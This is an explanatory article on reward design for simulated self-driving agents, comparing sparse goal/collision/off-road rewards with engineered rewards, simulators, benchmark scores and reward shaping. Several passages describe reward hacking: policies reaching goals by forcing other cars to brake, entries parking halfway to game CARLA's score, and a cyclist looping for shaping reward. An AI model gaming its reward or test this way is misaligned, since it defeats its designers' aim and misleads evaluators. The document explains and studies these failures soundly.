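# Minimal and engineered rewards for driving agents, and how the trained policies transfer

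## How does a driving agent learn from reward, and how is it tested?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and over many attempts learns to choose actions that bring more reward. The method has produced superhuman players of Go, chess and the video game Dota 2. Researchers also apply it to driving, nearly always in simulation, because a learner that begins with random steering needs far more experience than anyone could safely collect on real roads. The simulated driver is called the agent, and its policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions.

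The rules of chess define winning, but no rules define good driving in a form that a computer can score, so designers have to write the reward themselves. Some use a three-indicator reward, which depends only on whether the agent reached its goal, hit something or left the road. Others use an engineered reward, a weighted sum of many terms for things such as speed, comfort and lane position. The choice affects how the trained car behaves, and it may also affect how well the car handles traffic and roads that were not in its training.

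### One left turn

Suppose a driving agent has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction in a country that drives on the right, with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. A car is approaching at 15 metres per second and is 45 metres away, so it will reach the crossing point in three seconds. The agent needs about four seconds to clear the lane. It can go at once, which avoids a collision only if the other car brakes, or it can wait.

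In most of these simulators, the loop of observation, action and reward runs ten times a second. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical version. The observation is a list of 1,124 numbers describing the agent's own speed, size and goal, the positions and speeds of up to 31 other road users within 50 metres, and up to 128 short pieces of nearby road. A small neural network turns the list into an action, which is a displacement and a change of heading. The simulator then moves every vehicle, computes the reward and produces the next observation. One run of the scene is called an episode.

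Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the discounted total of the rewards over all the time steps, which Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the main thing an agent maximises:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the value Cornelisse and colleagues use, and ten steps a second, a reward of 1 is worth 0.55 now if it arrives after six seconds and 0.37 if it arrives after ten. So if the agent can reach its goal in six seconds by cutting across the oncoming car, or in ten by letting it pass, waiting reduces the value of the reward by a third. Discounting therefore favors reaching the goal sooner, even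 when no term in the reward depends on speed. Cornelisse and colleagues saw this in their agents, which tended to finish in as few steps as possible, whereas human drivers are content to arrive on time.

The usual learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The current policy drives for a while, and the algorithm estimates whether each action led to a better or worse return than expected from that situation. It then makes the better actions more probable and the worse ones less so. Its key feature is a limit on this update. Once an action's probability has moved about 20% from its old value in the favoured direction, moving it further brings no gain. The policy then collects new experience and the cycle repeats. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random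 policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82. Without any limit the average was −0.39, mostly because training went badly wrong on one task.

### The aim, the reward and the score

The designer's goals for the left turn are hard to write down. The car should not touch anything, force the oncoming driver to brake hard, or hold up the queue behind it forever, and it should do roughly what local drivers expect. Those expectations vary from place to place. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) mentions that drivers in Pittsburgh have their own customs about who goes first in a left turn.

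The training reward is a formula that stands in for this aim and can leave out much of it. Under a three-indicator reward, a policy that turns and makes the oncoming car brake sharply still gets the full reward for reaching the goal, and gets it sooner than if it had waited. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy collects reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

The test score is another separate formula, which a benchmark's makers fix for everyone, and it can include things the reward left out. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained one policy only on goals, collisions and road departures. Their benchmark gives zero to any run that fails on any of these, but it grades successful runs on comfort (20%), alignment with the lane (50%) and closeness to the lane's centre (30%). Training had rewarded none of these three qualities,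 and the policy did poorly on all of them. Such a result reflects the combination of reward and score as much as the policy.

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) conclude in *CaRL* that a reward should be designed so that the behaviour that maximises it also maximises the test score. This is sensible advice for doing well on a benchmark. Whether it produces good driving depends on how closely the score matches that aim, and scores, like rewards, leave some things out.

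### Simulators, and why speed matters

CARLA simulates invented towns in photorealistic detail, with cameras, laser scanners, weather and staged hazards along fixed routes. This detail makes it slow. Jaeger and colleagues report that restarting a scene can take up to 60 seconds. Even after they rewrote parts of the code for training, 10 million samples took between 22 and 32 hours on one graphics processor (GPU), or roughly 90 to 130 samples a second.

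nuPlan starts from real roads instead. Its makers recorded 1,282 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore, along with maps and the state of the traffic lights. The software under test takes the place of the recorded car and proposes a path, which a controller turns into physically possible motion. nuPlan serves mainly to test planners, and few people train in it by trial and error: Distelzweig and colleagues put the newer simulator PufferDrive at roughly 9,000 times its step rate.

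Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive all draw on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of about 500,000 nine-second traffic scenes, and reduce each scene to boxes that move over a map of lines. Waymax runs on accelerator chips and comes with rule-based traffic, but Distelzweig and colleagues judge it too slow for training at scale. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) reports more than a million simulated agent steps a second, which excludes the time a learner needs to run and update its network. *PufferDrive 2.0* (Cornelisse, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports speeds for the whole training loop on one consumer GPU: 50,000 steps a second for GPUDrive and 320,000 for PufferDrive. Their predecessor, Nocturne, reached 2,000. Training a policy to reach its goal 80% of the time took about 48 hours in Nocturne and about four minutes in PufferDrive.

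These rates are not exactly comparable, because PufferDrive counts a step for every learning agent in a scene and the CARLA figure counts a single car. PufferDrive is still far faster. In their 2026 experiments, Cornelisse and colleagues trained each policy for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on one GPU. The same number of steps would take about five years at the CARLA rate. Speed affects the choice of reward because an agent rewarded only at the end of a trip learns nothing until it has had some successes by chance, which takes less time in a fast simulator.

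Simulators gain speed partly by leaving out features of real driving. The first version of GPUDrive had no proper representation of lanes, so a designer could not easily have written a reward for staying in the middle of one. At the end of 2025, PufferDrive still listed traffic lights as a planned feature. Such omissions may partly explain why the rewards in this field are simple.

Almost all of this work also does without camera images. CARLA can render them, but Jaeger and colleagues trained their agent there on a bird's-eye map drawn from the simulator's record of where everything is. The reason is mostly speed. According to *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), photorealistic rendering is too slow for large-scale training, while lists of vehicles and lanes take little computation. An exception is the simulator *Pictura* (2026), which draws the road from each agent's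 viewpoint but shows other road users as coloured blocks. The results in this field are therefore mostly about how agents decide what to do, assuming perfect perception. In PufferDrive, for example, the agent at the junction receives the position of the oncoming car even if a truck blocks its view.

### Who drives the other cars

Whether it is safe to turn first depends on what controls the oncoming car, and three arrangements are common.

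In self-play, copies of the same policy drive the other vehicles. They improve together, from random swerving to competent driving, and nobody has to supply a model of other drivers. But the copies can settle on a convention that other drivers may not follow. For example, if every copy has learned to brake for a car turning left, turning first is safe among copies but may not be safe around other drivers.

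The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) is a formula for following the car in front:

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (d/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its desired speed, s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, d is the gap the car should keep, and a is its maximum acceleration. The exponent δ sets how gently the car approaches v₀. On an empty road it speeds up to v₀ and stays there; when the gap shrinks towards d, it eases off and then brakes. An IDM car keeps to the centre of its lane and responds to what is in front of it there. It may brake once the turning car is in its path, but it does not adjust to that car beforehand. In nuPlan, only the vehicles follow IDM, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded movements.

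In log replay, every road user repeats the path that a real one took on the day of the recording, whatever the tested car does. If the human driver waited at the junction and the agent goes, the oncoming car drives straight into it. Replay is the only one of the three arrangements in which the other traffic moves exactly as people moved, and the only one in which it cannot react to the agent.

Cornelisse and colleagues test their policies in all three settings because each exposes a different failure. Self-play tests whether the policy is consistent with itself, IDM tests whether it copes with simple reactive traffic, and replay tests whether it fits human habits. None of the settings includes a human who reacts, and the researchers say that performance on real roads remains an open question.

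### What the scores measure

The simplest score is the collision rate, the share of test scenes in which the agent touches another road user. In log replay, this includes collisions the agent did not cause, such as when a replayed car runs into it from behind, so many benchmarks also report at-fault collisions. The two measures can rank policies differently. On 10,000 replayed scenes, Cornelisse and colleagues compared a plain self-play policy with SMART, a model that imitates recorded drivers. SMART collided more often (4.4% of scenes against 2.7%) but was at fault less often (1.6% against 2.1%).

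The benchmark's rules define fault. Under the rules that Distelzweig and colleagues use, modelled on nuPlan's, the tested car is at fault if it drives into something stationary, runs into something ahead, or makes any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist. It is not at fault if it was standing still. In a side-on collision with another vehicle, it is at fault only if it appeared to be changing lanes. If the agent turns left too early and an oncoming car hits its side, the crash may well not count as the agent's fault, because a clean turn along the marked path need not look like a lane change, though a traffic court would probably disagree.

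CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the penalty starts at 1 and each offence multiplies it by a fixed factor: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.7 for running a red light. Competitors discovered that they could score higher by stopping early. A car that hits another vehicle once in every quarter of the route scores 100 × 0.6⁴, or 13, if it finishes, but 50 × 0.6², or 18, if it parks halfway. CARLA's organisers decided that this went against the spirit of the contest and changed the formula in March 2025. Under the *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the penalty is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of the offences, each with its own weight), and a vehicle collision has a weight of 0.7. The same car now scores 26 for finishing and 21 for parking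 halfway. Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, and the CARLA results of Jaeger and colleagues use the older formula.

nuPlan's closed-loop score has a similar two-part build. ("Closed-loop" means that the tested car's actions change what happens next, where an open-loop test only compares its plan with what the human did.) Some conditions act as multipliers: no at-fault collision, staying on the drivable area, making progress, driving in the right direction. A zero on any of them wipes out the scene. The rest is a weighted average, with weight 5 for keeping enough time to collision (the time until impact if both vehicles carry on as they are), 5 for progress along the route, 4 for the speed limit and 2 for comfort. A car that does everything right but gives a horribly jerky ride still gets 14/16, or 88 on the usual scale of 100. High scores are also easier to get than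 they look. On Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes, a rule-based planner that mostly follows its lane and checks for collisions scores 92 in Distelzweig and colleagues' tests, so a good result there is weak evidence that a policy can handle our left turn.

The Waymo realism score measures how closely simulated driving resembles recorded human driving. It compares eight-second simulations with the real recordings on how vehicles move, how they interact and how they keep to the map, and combines the results into one number. In Distelzweig and colleagues' measurements, the human recordings score only 0.80 and random motion scores 0.41, so the useful range is roughly 0.4 to 0.8. SMART scores 0.74, IDM, a formula for following the car in front, scores 0.67, and the policy that learned from the three-indicator reward scores 0.64.

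## Why reward only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road?

The three-indicator reward fits on one line. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, give each vehicle at every time step

r = 1.0 · [goal reached] − 0.75 · [collided] − 0.75 · [off road]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens at that step and 0 otherwise. On almost every step all three are 0 and the vehicle receives no reward, so researchers call such a reward sparse. No term depends on speed, lane position, comfort or the convenience of other drivers.

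The purpose of the work partly explains the choice of reward. Cornelisse and colleagues wanted simulated traffic in which engineers could test a self-driving car. That traffic had to be reliable, which for ordinary driving means that cars get where they are going without accidental crashes. When a background car crashes for no good reason, somebody has to find out whether the crash reveals something about the car under test or is just noise.

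### Where the reward came from

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke and colleagues, 2018) made an early case for a short reward, using a real car. A two-seat electric car learned to follow 250 metres of private road with a single camera. The reward was the car's forward speed, and the episode ended when the safety driver took over, so the policy learned to maximise the distance between interventions. In the best version it learned the route in 11 attempts, or about 15 minutes. Kendall and colleagues argued against rewarding closeness to the middle of the lane, because a policy trained that way can be no better than the intuition of whoever designed the reward. They also acknowledged that with their own reward the car might learn to avoid difficult manoeuvres such as turning across traffic, and that as it improved, interventions would become too rare for it to learn much from them.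 Their reward is closer to a progress reward than to the three-indicator one, since the car is rewarded for every metre.

Simulators built on recorded traffic introduced destinations as goals. In *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), a car's goal is the place where the human driver was when the recording ended. A car that got there received 80 points and left the scene. A car that hit another vehicle or a road edge also left, and its only penalty was losing the points it could still have earned. In their own experiments, Vinitsky and colleagues added up to 0.6 points per step for being near the goal and close to the human driver's final speed and heading. They did this to get good policies, but acknowledged that it certainly changes the optimal policy. Even with this added reward and three billion steps of training, only 71.7% of vehicles reached their goals, and 20.3% hit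 something.

In *CtRL-Sim*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2024) kept the same three events because Nocturne already reported them. A car got 1 point for reaching the goal and −10 for hitting a vehicle or a road edge, but it also got up to 1 point per step for its distance from the nearest vehicle and up to 1 more for its distance from the road edge. A learner that maximised the sum could therefore earn as much in one step by staying 15 metres from every other vehicle as by reaching its goal. CtRL-Sim avoids this problem because it imitates recorded driving and uses the reward components separately, to adjust how careful a car is.

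GPUDrive used the most minimal reward. By default, Kazemkhani and colleagues gave 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and they left the optional collision penalties off in their experiments. Their agents reached 95% of their goals on 1,000 training scenes, but the researchers described them as "extremely aggressive about reaching their goals". The 2025 formula adds penalties for colliding and leaving the road to this default. In their 2026 paper, Cornelisse and colleagues simplified the weights further, to +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for either failure.

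### Reasons for keeping it short

One reason is that a computer can check these events without judgement. A collision means that two rectangles overlap, leaving the road means touching a line that the map marks as a road edge, and arriving means being within a set distance of a point. Penalising driving that is "too close" or "uncomfortable" would mean choosing and justifying a threshold for each. The simulator already detects collisions, and the recordings supply the goals. However, errors in the map can affect these checks. Kazemkhani and colleagues estimate that about 2% of goals in the Waymo data are unreachable because of labelling mistakes, such as a car-park exit marked as a solid edge. GPUDrive makes those vehicles repeat their recorded paths instead of letting the policy control them.

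This reward also has less to tune. Only the proportions between the weights affect which policy is best, so a designer with three indicators has two ratios to set. Engineered rewards have many more, and designers typically add terms one at a time until the driving looks right. The 2026 paper calls this labour-intensive and brittle. Its example is Gigaflow, a large self-play system whose reward has nine individually tuned terms.

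A short reward makes results easier to interpret. Cornelisse and colleagues chose their task in 2025 partly for this reason. They measured the share of agents that reached their goals, collided or went off the road, and they rewarded or penalised those same events, so a bad score points directly to the event that went wrong. In 2026, they used a minimal reward because they wanted to measure how much a little human driving data improves a policy. With that reward, any gain in human-like behaviour had to come from the data. These are good reasons to use the reward in an experiment, but they are not evidence that it produces the best driver.

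Some designers hope that good habits will emerge without any reward for them. The documentation of highway-env, a simple simulator maintained by the Farama Foundation, argues against rewarding a safe following distance directly, because a car that may face sudden braking ahead should learn to keep its distance to avoid a crash. This argument holds only if cars in the training traffic sometimes brake suddenly. If they never do, following closely brings no penalty, and the policy has no reason to stop doing it.

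Fast simulators make it practical to learn from such a sparse signal. In describing PufferDrive, Cornelisse and colleagues argue that PPO can optimise a sparse reward given billions of samples and an occasional success, and Waymo scenes are small enough that a car steering at random sometimes reaches its goal. PufferDrive reproduces in about 15 minutes a result that took GPUDrive 24 hours.

The main objection is that driving well requires following shared conventions as well as arriving safely. The 2026 paper, which itself uses the sparse reward, warns that an agent trained only to arrive safely may drive in reverse, sideways or on the wrong side of the road.

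### Choices that the formula leaves open

Two teams can report the same "goal, collision and off-road" reward but train their agents on quite different tasks. The *PufferDrive simulator guide* from Emerge Lab, which developed GPUDrive and PufferDrive, lists some of the settings users must choose. The table compares PufferDrive's defaults with three earlier set-ups.

| Set-up | Goal, collision, off-road | What counts as arriving | After arriving | After a crash |
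|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nocturne (Vinitsky and colleagues) | +80, 0, 0, before added terms | Within 1 m, near the recorded speed and heading | Leaves the scene | Leaves the scene |
| GPUDrive defaults (Kazemkhani and colleagues) | +1, 0, 0 | Within an adjustable distance | Leaves the scene | Leaves only if the user chooses this |
| 2025 experiment (Cornelisse and colleagues) | +1, −0.75, −0.75 | Within 2 m | Leaves the scene | Drives on and can collect more penalties |
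| PufferDrive defaults (Emerge Lab) | +1, −1, −1, and a small penalty for changing speed | Within 2 m and below a set speed | Returns to its start, with no other cars | Drives on |

The weights vary most. *Threat-guided Policy-aware Scene Perturbation for Safe Autonomous Driving with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses GPUDrive, but with +0.5 for the goal, −3.5 for a collision and −0.75 for leaving the road, alongside the simulator's other reward terms. Its collision penalty is seven times the size of the goal reward, compared with three quarters in the 2025 experiment. The effect of the weights can also depend on how the simulator handles crashes. In the 2026 set-up, the simulator removes a car when it collides, so the car receives the 3.5 penalty only once. A car that leaves the road stays in the scene and can receive the 0.75 penalty at every step. After five steps, or half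 a second, those penalties can total 3.75, which is more than the penalty for a collision.

The definition of arriving also matters. In the 2025 experiment, a car can cross its 2-metre circle at any speed and then disappears, so it never has to stop for a queue on the far side. Cornelisse and colleagues remove cars at the goal because it is unclear what they should do next. PufferDrive partly addresses this problem by limiting arrival speed. In its suggested settings for CARLA towns, Emerge Lab notes that lowering the maximum arrival speed discourages speeding, so the goal definition serves the same purpose as a speed term in the reward.

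PufferDrive can also give a car a new goal each time it reaches one, so it has to keep driving. Emerge Lab reports that with this option, 300-step episodes and two to three billion training steps, agents reach more than 95% of their goals in two CARLA towns, with collisions and road departures in about 3% of episodes. These episodes last more than three times as long as a nine-second Waymo scene, which leaves more time for something to go wrong, so the failure rates are hard to compare directly.

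The designer also has to decide what happens after a crash. Cornelisse and colleagues describe three options in 2025, each with its own effect on learning:

- **Carry on.** The car pays a penalty and keeps driving. Early in training, a randomly steering car hits road edges far more often than it reaches its goal, so nearly all its feedback is negative. PPO may then learn to expect the worst from any movement, and the car freezes. A large enough bonus for trying varied actions prevents this.
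- **Remove the car, with no penalty.** A crash costs only the chance of reaching the goal. Most early feedback is then zero instead of negative, and the first accidental successes pull the policy towards the goal. The drawback is that cars never experience what follows a crash, and may behave oddly in a test that leaves them on the road.
- **Stop the car where it is.** This is closest to reality, but the other cars now have to learn to drive around wrecks.

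They chose to let cars keep driving after a collision, so a car that hits another vehicle once and then reaches its goal still finishes with 0.25 points, before discounting. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which uses an engineered reward, agents instead halt after an infraction and become obstacles for everyone else. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a collision ends a car's run only if that car's randomly drawn collision penalty is at least 0.5.

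Finally, the time limit adds to the pressure to hurry that discounting already creates. Nocturne allows eight seconds because, as Vinitsky and colleagues point out, cars could otherwise solve every scene by creeping forward. The 2025 experiment allows 91 steps, or about nine seconds. Human drivers reached all these goals in that time, but traffic made up of copies of the policy unfolds differently from the recording, and a car that gives way where the human did not may arrive too late and receive no reward.

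### What the 2025 experiment found

Cornelisse and colleagues trained their agents by self-play in GPUDrive. One policy controlled up to 64 vehicles in each scene, each acting on its own view. The scenes had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Each vehicle received the positions of others within 50 metres and up to 200 points of nearby road. It had no memory of earlier steps and chose among 91 combinations of acceleration and steering. The neural network was small, with about 50,000 parameters. Training took about two billion steps, which ran in 24 hours on one GPU.

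To find out how many different scenes a policy needs, they trained on sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. With 10,000 or more, they found no significant difference between performance on training scenes and on new ones. Vinitsky and colleagues had seen the same gap close at 10,000 scenes in Nocturne, with much weaker policies. The results for the policy trained on 10,000 scenes, averaged over scenes, were:

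| Test | Goals reached | Collided | Off road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scenes | 99.84% | 0.38% | 0.26% |
| 10,000 unseen scenes | 99.81% | 0.44% | 0.31% |
| Training scenes, without cars that start beside their goals | 99.40% | 0.5% | 0.6% |

The last row comes from a footnote but deserves more attention. Many vehicles in the Waymo data are parked or barely move, so they start next to their goals and succeed by staying put. Kazemkhani and colleagues report that these make up 25–75% of vehicles in many scenes. When Cornelisse and colleagues counted only cars that had to drive more than 2 metres, the share that missed their goals rose from 0.16% to 0.60%, and the off-road rate more than doubled. The policy still does well, but the headline numbers overstate how well.

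They also make it look more reliable than it is because a scene contains many vehicles, and about 9% of the unseen scenes had at least one failure. (The paper gives the count as 896 in one place and 862 in another.) This is consistent with a low failure rate per vehicle. If each of ten cars fails 1% of the time, and the failures are independent, roughly one scene in ten contains a failure. The scene rate matters for testing, the agents' intended use. Cornelisse and colleagues give one faulty scenario in ten as an example of a rate that would make test results time-consuming to interpret, and they accept that their agents are not yet reliable enough for fully automated testing.

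In the worst failures, cars left the road at roundabouts, tight corners and narrow entrances, which were especially hard for large vehicles. Cars also collided at junctions, on fast roads and in crowded scenes where one car had to let another through. Those with distant goals tried to squeeze past others before time ran out. Some of these failures reflect rare road layouts, but the squeezing past comes at least partly from the task's time limit.

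For comparison, Cornelisse and colleagues report in a later revision of the paper that the best models in Waymo's 2024 contest for simulated traffic collide about 4% of the time and leave the road 1–2% of the time. This comparison somewhat favours the self-play agents, because they were trained specifically to avoid these failures, while the contest rewards resemblance to human driving. The agents crash about once every 10 kilometres, far more often than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, for whom the paper cites one crash per 24,800 kilometres. The simulator counts any contact as a crash, so the two rates do not measure quite the same thing, but the gap of more than a thousandfold is too large for that difference to explain. The revision also reports that Gigaflow achieves 100,000 to a million kilometres between crashes in self-play.

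The experiment does show that the policy had not simply memorised its training scenes, but this is a fairly narrow kind of generalisation. The unseen scenes came from the same dataset, lasted the same nine seconds, ran in the same simulator and contained copies of the same driver.

### When the goal is behind the car

Cornelisse and colleagues tested a broader kind of generalisation by changing only the destination. In nearly all the training data, a car's goal lies ahead of it. Among 4.2 million vehicles in about 129,000 scenes, only 0.73% made a U-turn and 1.13% reversed, and most of those that reversed were backing out of a parking space. So the researchers moved the goals behind the cars in 13 test scenes with 27 cars, chosen so that the new goals were reachable.

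With the original goals, every car had succeeded without colliding or leaving the road. With the new ones, 53.5% reached their goals, 10.0% collided and 6.7% left the road. The most common failure, at 41.7%, was a car that neither collided nor left the road but did not turn round in time to reach its goal. These figures are uncertain because there were so few scenes. The reported spread between scenes implies a standard error of about 11 percentage points for the goal rate, but the fall from 100% is far larger than that.

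The reward was the same before and after the change, and it still correctly described the task of reaching the goal without colliding or leaving the road. The policy lacked experience of goals that required turning round. A simple reward does not restrict where the goal can be, but the policy learns only the manoeuvres that its training scenes require.

The researchers then continued training the policy on the 13 altered scenes. Within 15 minutes it reached every goal, with cars making U-turns where needed. They did not have to change the reward, which is an advantage of the short formula. A term that rewarded getting closer to the goal at each step, like the one in Nocturne, could have discouraged a car from first driving further from its goal to find room to turn.

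But the policy was tested on the same scenes it had practised on. The result shows that it could learn the manoeuvre quickly, but not whether it learned to turn round in general or just learned 13 solutions. Finding out would require testing it on other scenes with goals behind the cars. The original 10,000-scene test would also need repeating, to check that the extra training had not damaged ordinary driving. Emerge Lab's *Evaluations and benchmarks* now includes small maps for reversing, U-turns and turns that need several changes of direction. These are meant for quick checks that training works, so a good result on one of them again shows that a policy can learn a manoeuvre it has practised.

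## What do engineered rewards add, and why do designers use them?

Random steering succeeds often enough in short Waymo scenes for a sparse reward to work, but it will practically never complete the one-to-two-kilometre CARLA routes on which Jaeger and colleagues test. Designers who train on such routes usually add reward terms that give the car feedback along the way. They also add terms for qualities they want in the trained policy, such as a smooth ride.

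### Which action earned the reward?

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of many actions led to a reward. Suppose a car must choose ten times in a row between steering left, steering right and going straight, and one wrong choice puts it off the road. If it chooses at random and receives a reward only on arrival, it succeeds on average once in 3¹⁰, or 59,049, attempts. Until it first succeeds, every attempt earns zero reward, so the learner cannot tell a good first choice from a bad one.

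If the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for each correct choice, a third of all attempts earn something at the first choice, so the learner soon finds the right option there and can move on to the second. A learner that repeated every rewarded choice would fail about 20 times on average before its first arrival. Real learners don't repeat rewarded choices so consistently, but a reward that arrives soon after the action that earned it (a dense reward) helps them for the same reason.

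Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) measured the effect in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*. Their agent drove in CARLA using a single front camera. It was normally rewarded for matching a desired speed, which fell towards zero near a red light or an obstacle. In one version, they fixed the desired speed at 40 km/h, so the agent had to learn braking from what happened when it ran a light or hit something: it received a penalty of 1 and the episode ended. After 20 million steps, this agent obeyed 31% of traffic lights and avoided 42% of pedestrians. An agent that ignored the lights would have obeyed about 25% of them, because they were green a quarter of the time. With the full reward, the agent obeyed about 98% of lights and avoided about 82% of pedestrians.

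The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of dense feedback. With the desired speed fixed at 40 km/h, an agent stopped at a red light gave up a full point at every step, so the altered reward discouraged braking.

### The usual terms

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) catalogues the rewards used in around 100 CARLA papers. Of these, 72 penalise collisions, but only 26 reward reaching the goal. The table shows how many papers the review lists under each of the main engineered terms.

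| Term | What it measures | Intended behaviour | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Difference from a target speed | Keep moving, but not too fast | 59 |
| Lane centring | Sideways distance from the middle of the lane or route | Stay in the lane | 38 |
| Heading | Angle between the car and the lane | Drive straight | 31 |
| Steering | Large or sudden steering commands | Give a smooth ride | 21 |
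| Traffic rules | Red lights run, stop signs ignored | Obey signals | 7 |
| Jerk | How quickly acceleration changes | Give a smooth ride | 4 |
| Time to collision | Time until impact if both vehicles carry on as they are | Brake early | 2 |
| Headway | Time the car needs to cover the gap to the vehicle ahead | Keep a safe distance | 1 |

The count for traffic rules is misleadingly low because some designers account for red lights in the target speed, as Toromanoff and colleagues did, or end the episode when the car runs one.

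Each term can take several forms. A collision penalty may be a fixed number, in which case a scrape in a car park incurs the same penalty as a crash at full speed. Abouelazm and colleagues describe an alternative that multiplies the penalty by (speed² + 0.5), so the penalty for a collision at 10 metres per second is about 22 times that for one at 2. A car can earn a reward for distance travelled even when it is driving away from its destination, so they recommend measuring distance along the route.

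Time to collision and headway are easy to confuse. If two cars are 20 metres apart and both travel at 20 metres per second, the headway is one second but the time to collision is infinite, because the gap is not closing. If the front car slows to 10 metres per second, the time to collision becomes two seconds. Abouelazm and colleagues prefer time to collision as a warning, since a low value always signals danger. But it does not penalise tailgating at a steady speed.

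An important failure in a left turn across traffic is making the oncoming driver brake. In *A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning*, Zhu and Zhao (2021) list a penalty for blocking vehicles that have the right of way, but they cite only one study that uses it. They also note that most designers use a weighted sum of reward terms, and that the weights are difficult to balance.

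### The Roach reward

Roach, short for "RL coach", is a CARLA planner that Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021) introduced in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*. It sees a bird's-eye map of its surroundings, and its purpose is to teach other agents that drive from camera images. At each step it receives

r = 1 − |v − v\*|/6 − 0.5d − θ − 0.1 · [steering changed] + terminal reward

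Here v is the car's speed and v\* is the desired speed, both in metres per second; d is the car's distance in metres from the centre line of its route; and θ is the angle in radians between the car and that line. The bracket equals 1 if the steering command has changed by more than 0.01 since the last step. A car travelling at 5 metres per second on an empty road, 0.4 metres off centre, pointing 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) off line and changing its steering by more than 0.01, receives 0.83 − 0.20 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.48 for that step, compared with 1 for perfect driving.

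The terminal reward is zero until the episode ends. Colliding, running a red light or missing a stop sign gives a reward of −1 − v, where v is the speed in metres per second, so a crash at 6 metres per second gives −7. Straying more than 3.5 metres from the route gives −1, as does moving slower than 0.1 metres per second for 90 seconds.

Hand-written rules supply the desired values. A route-finding algorithm draws the centre line before the car sets off, including where the car should change lanes. Zhang and colleagues set the desired speed, v\*, using the hazard detector from the Autopilot, a rule-based driver that comes with CARLA. The detector reads the exact positions of vehicles, pedestrians, red lights and stop signs from the simulator. If nothing is in the way, v\* is 6 metres per second (about 22 km/h). If the detector finds a hazard, v\* falls in proportion to the car's distance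 from the hazard and reaches zero close to it. In our left turn, the oncoming car lowers the desired speed only if it is inside the area the detector checks.

This design comes from Toromanoff and colleagues, who added the heading term because their agents were weaving within the lane. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues call this reward "somewhat supervisory" because it teaches the agent a target speed for each situation and a path to follow. To that extent, the agent is copying a rule-based driver.

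Roach's training algorithm also helps with credit assignment, separately from the reward. When an episode ends in a collision or a missed signal, the algorithm nudges the policy towards slowing down in the situations it met over the last 100 steps, or ten seconds. If the car got stuck, it nudges the policy towards accelerating instead. With all this guidance, Roach learned to drive in 10 million steps, which took less than a week on a machine with one GPU.

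### Adding hints without changing the aim

An extra reward can speed up learning but also change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out when it does not in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might be higher the closer the car is to its goal. The extra reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ is

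F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Whatever potential the designer chooses, adding F leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: an added reward of any other form may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the environment.

The first part follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode:

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = −Φ(s₀)

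Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel, provided the potential is zero when the episode ends. The remaining term depends only on the starting situation s₀, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of the policies stays the same.

For example, suppose a car starts at A, passes a halfway point B and then reaches its goal, where it earns a reward of 1. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 0.5 at B and 0 elsewhere. Driving from A to B earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The last step earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is worth 0.45 at the start. The return is 0.90, the same as without the extra reward, but half of it arrives a step earlier. If the car turns back from B to A, it loses 0.5, which is also worth 0.45 at the start and cancels what it earned by reaching B, so driving in circles gains nothing.

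If the agent instead gets a plain bonus of 0.5 for every arrival at B, driving straight to the goal returns 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Shuttling between A and B forever returns 0.5 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …), or about 2.6, so the best policy never reaches the goal. This kind of failure has happened in practice, when a simulated cyclist rewarded for progress towards its goal learned to ride in a loop. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known cases to rewards that were not based on a potential.

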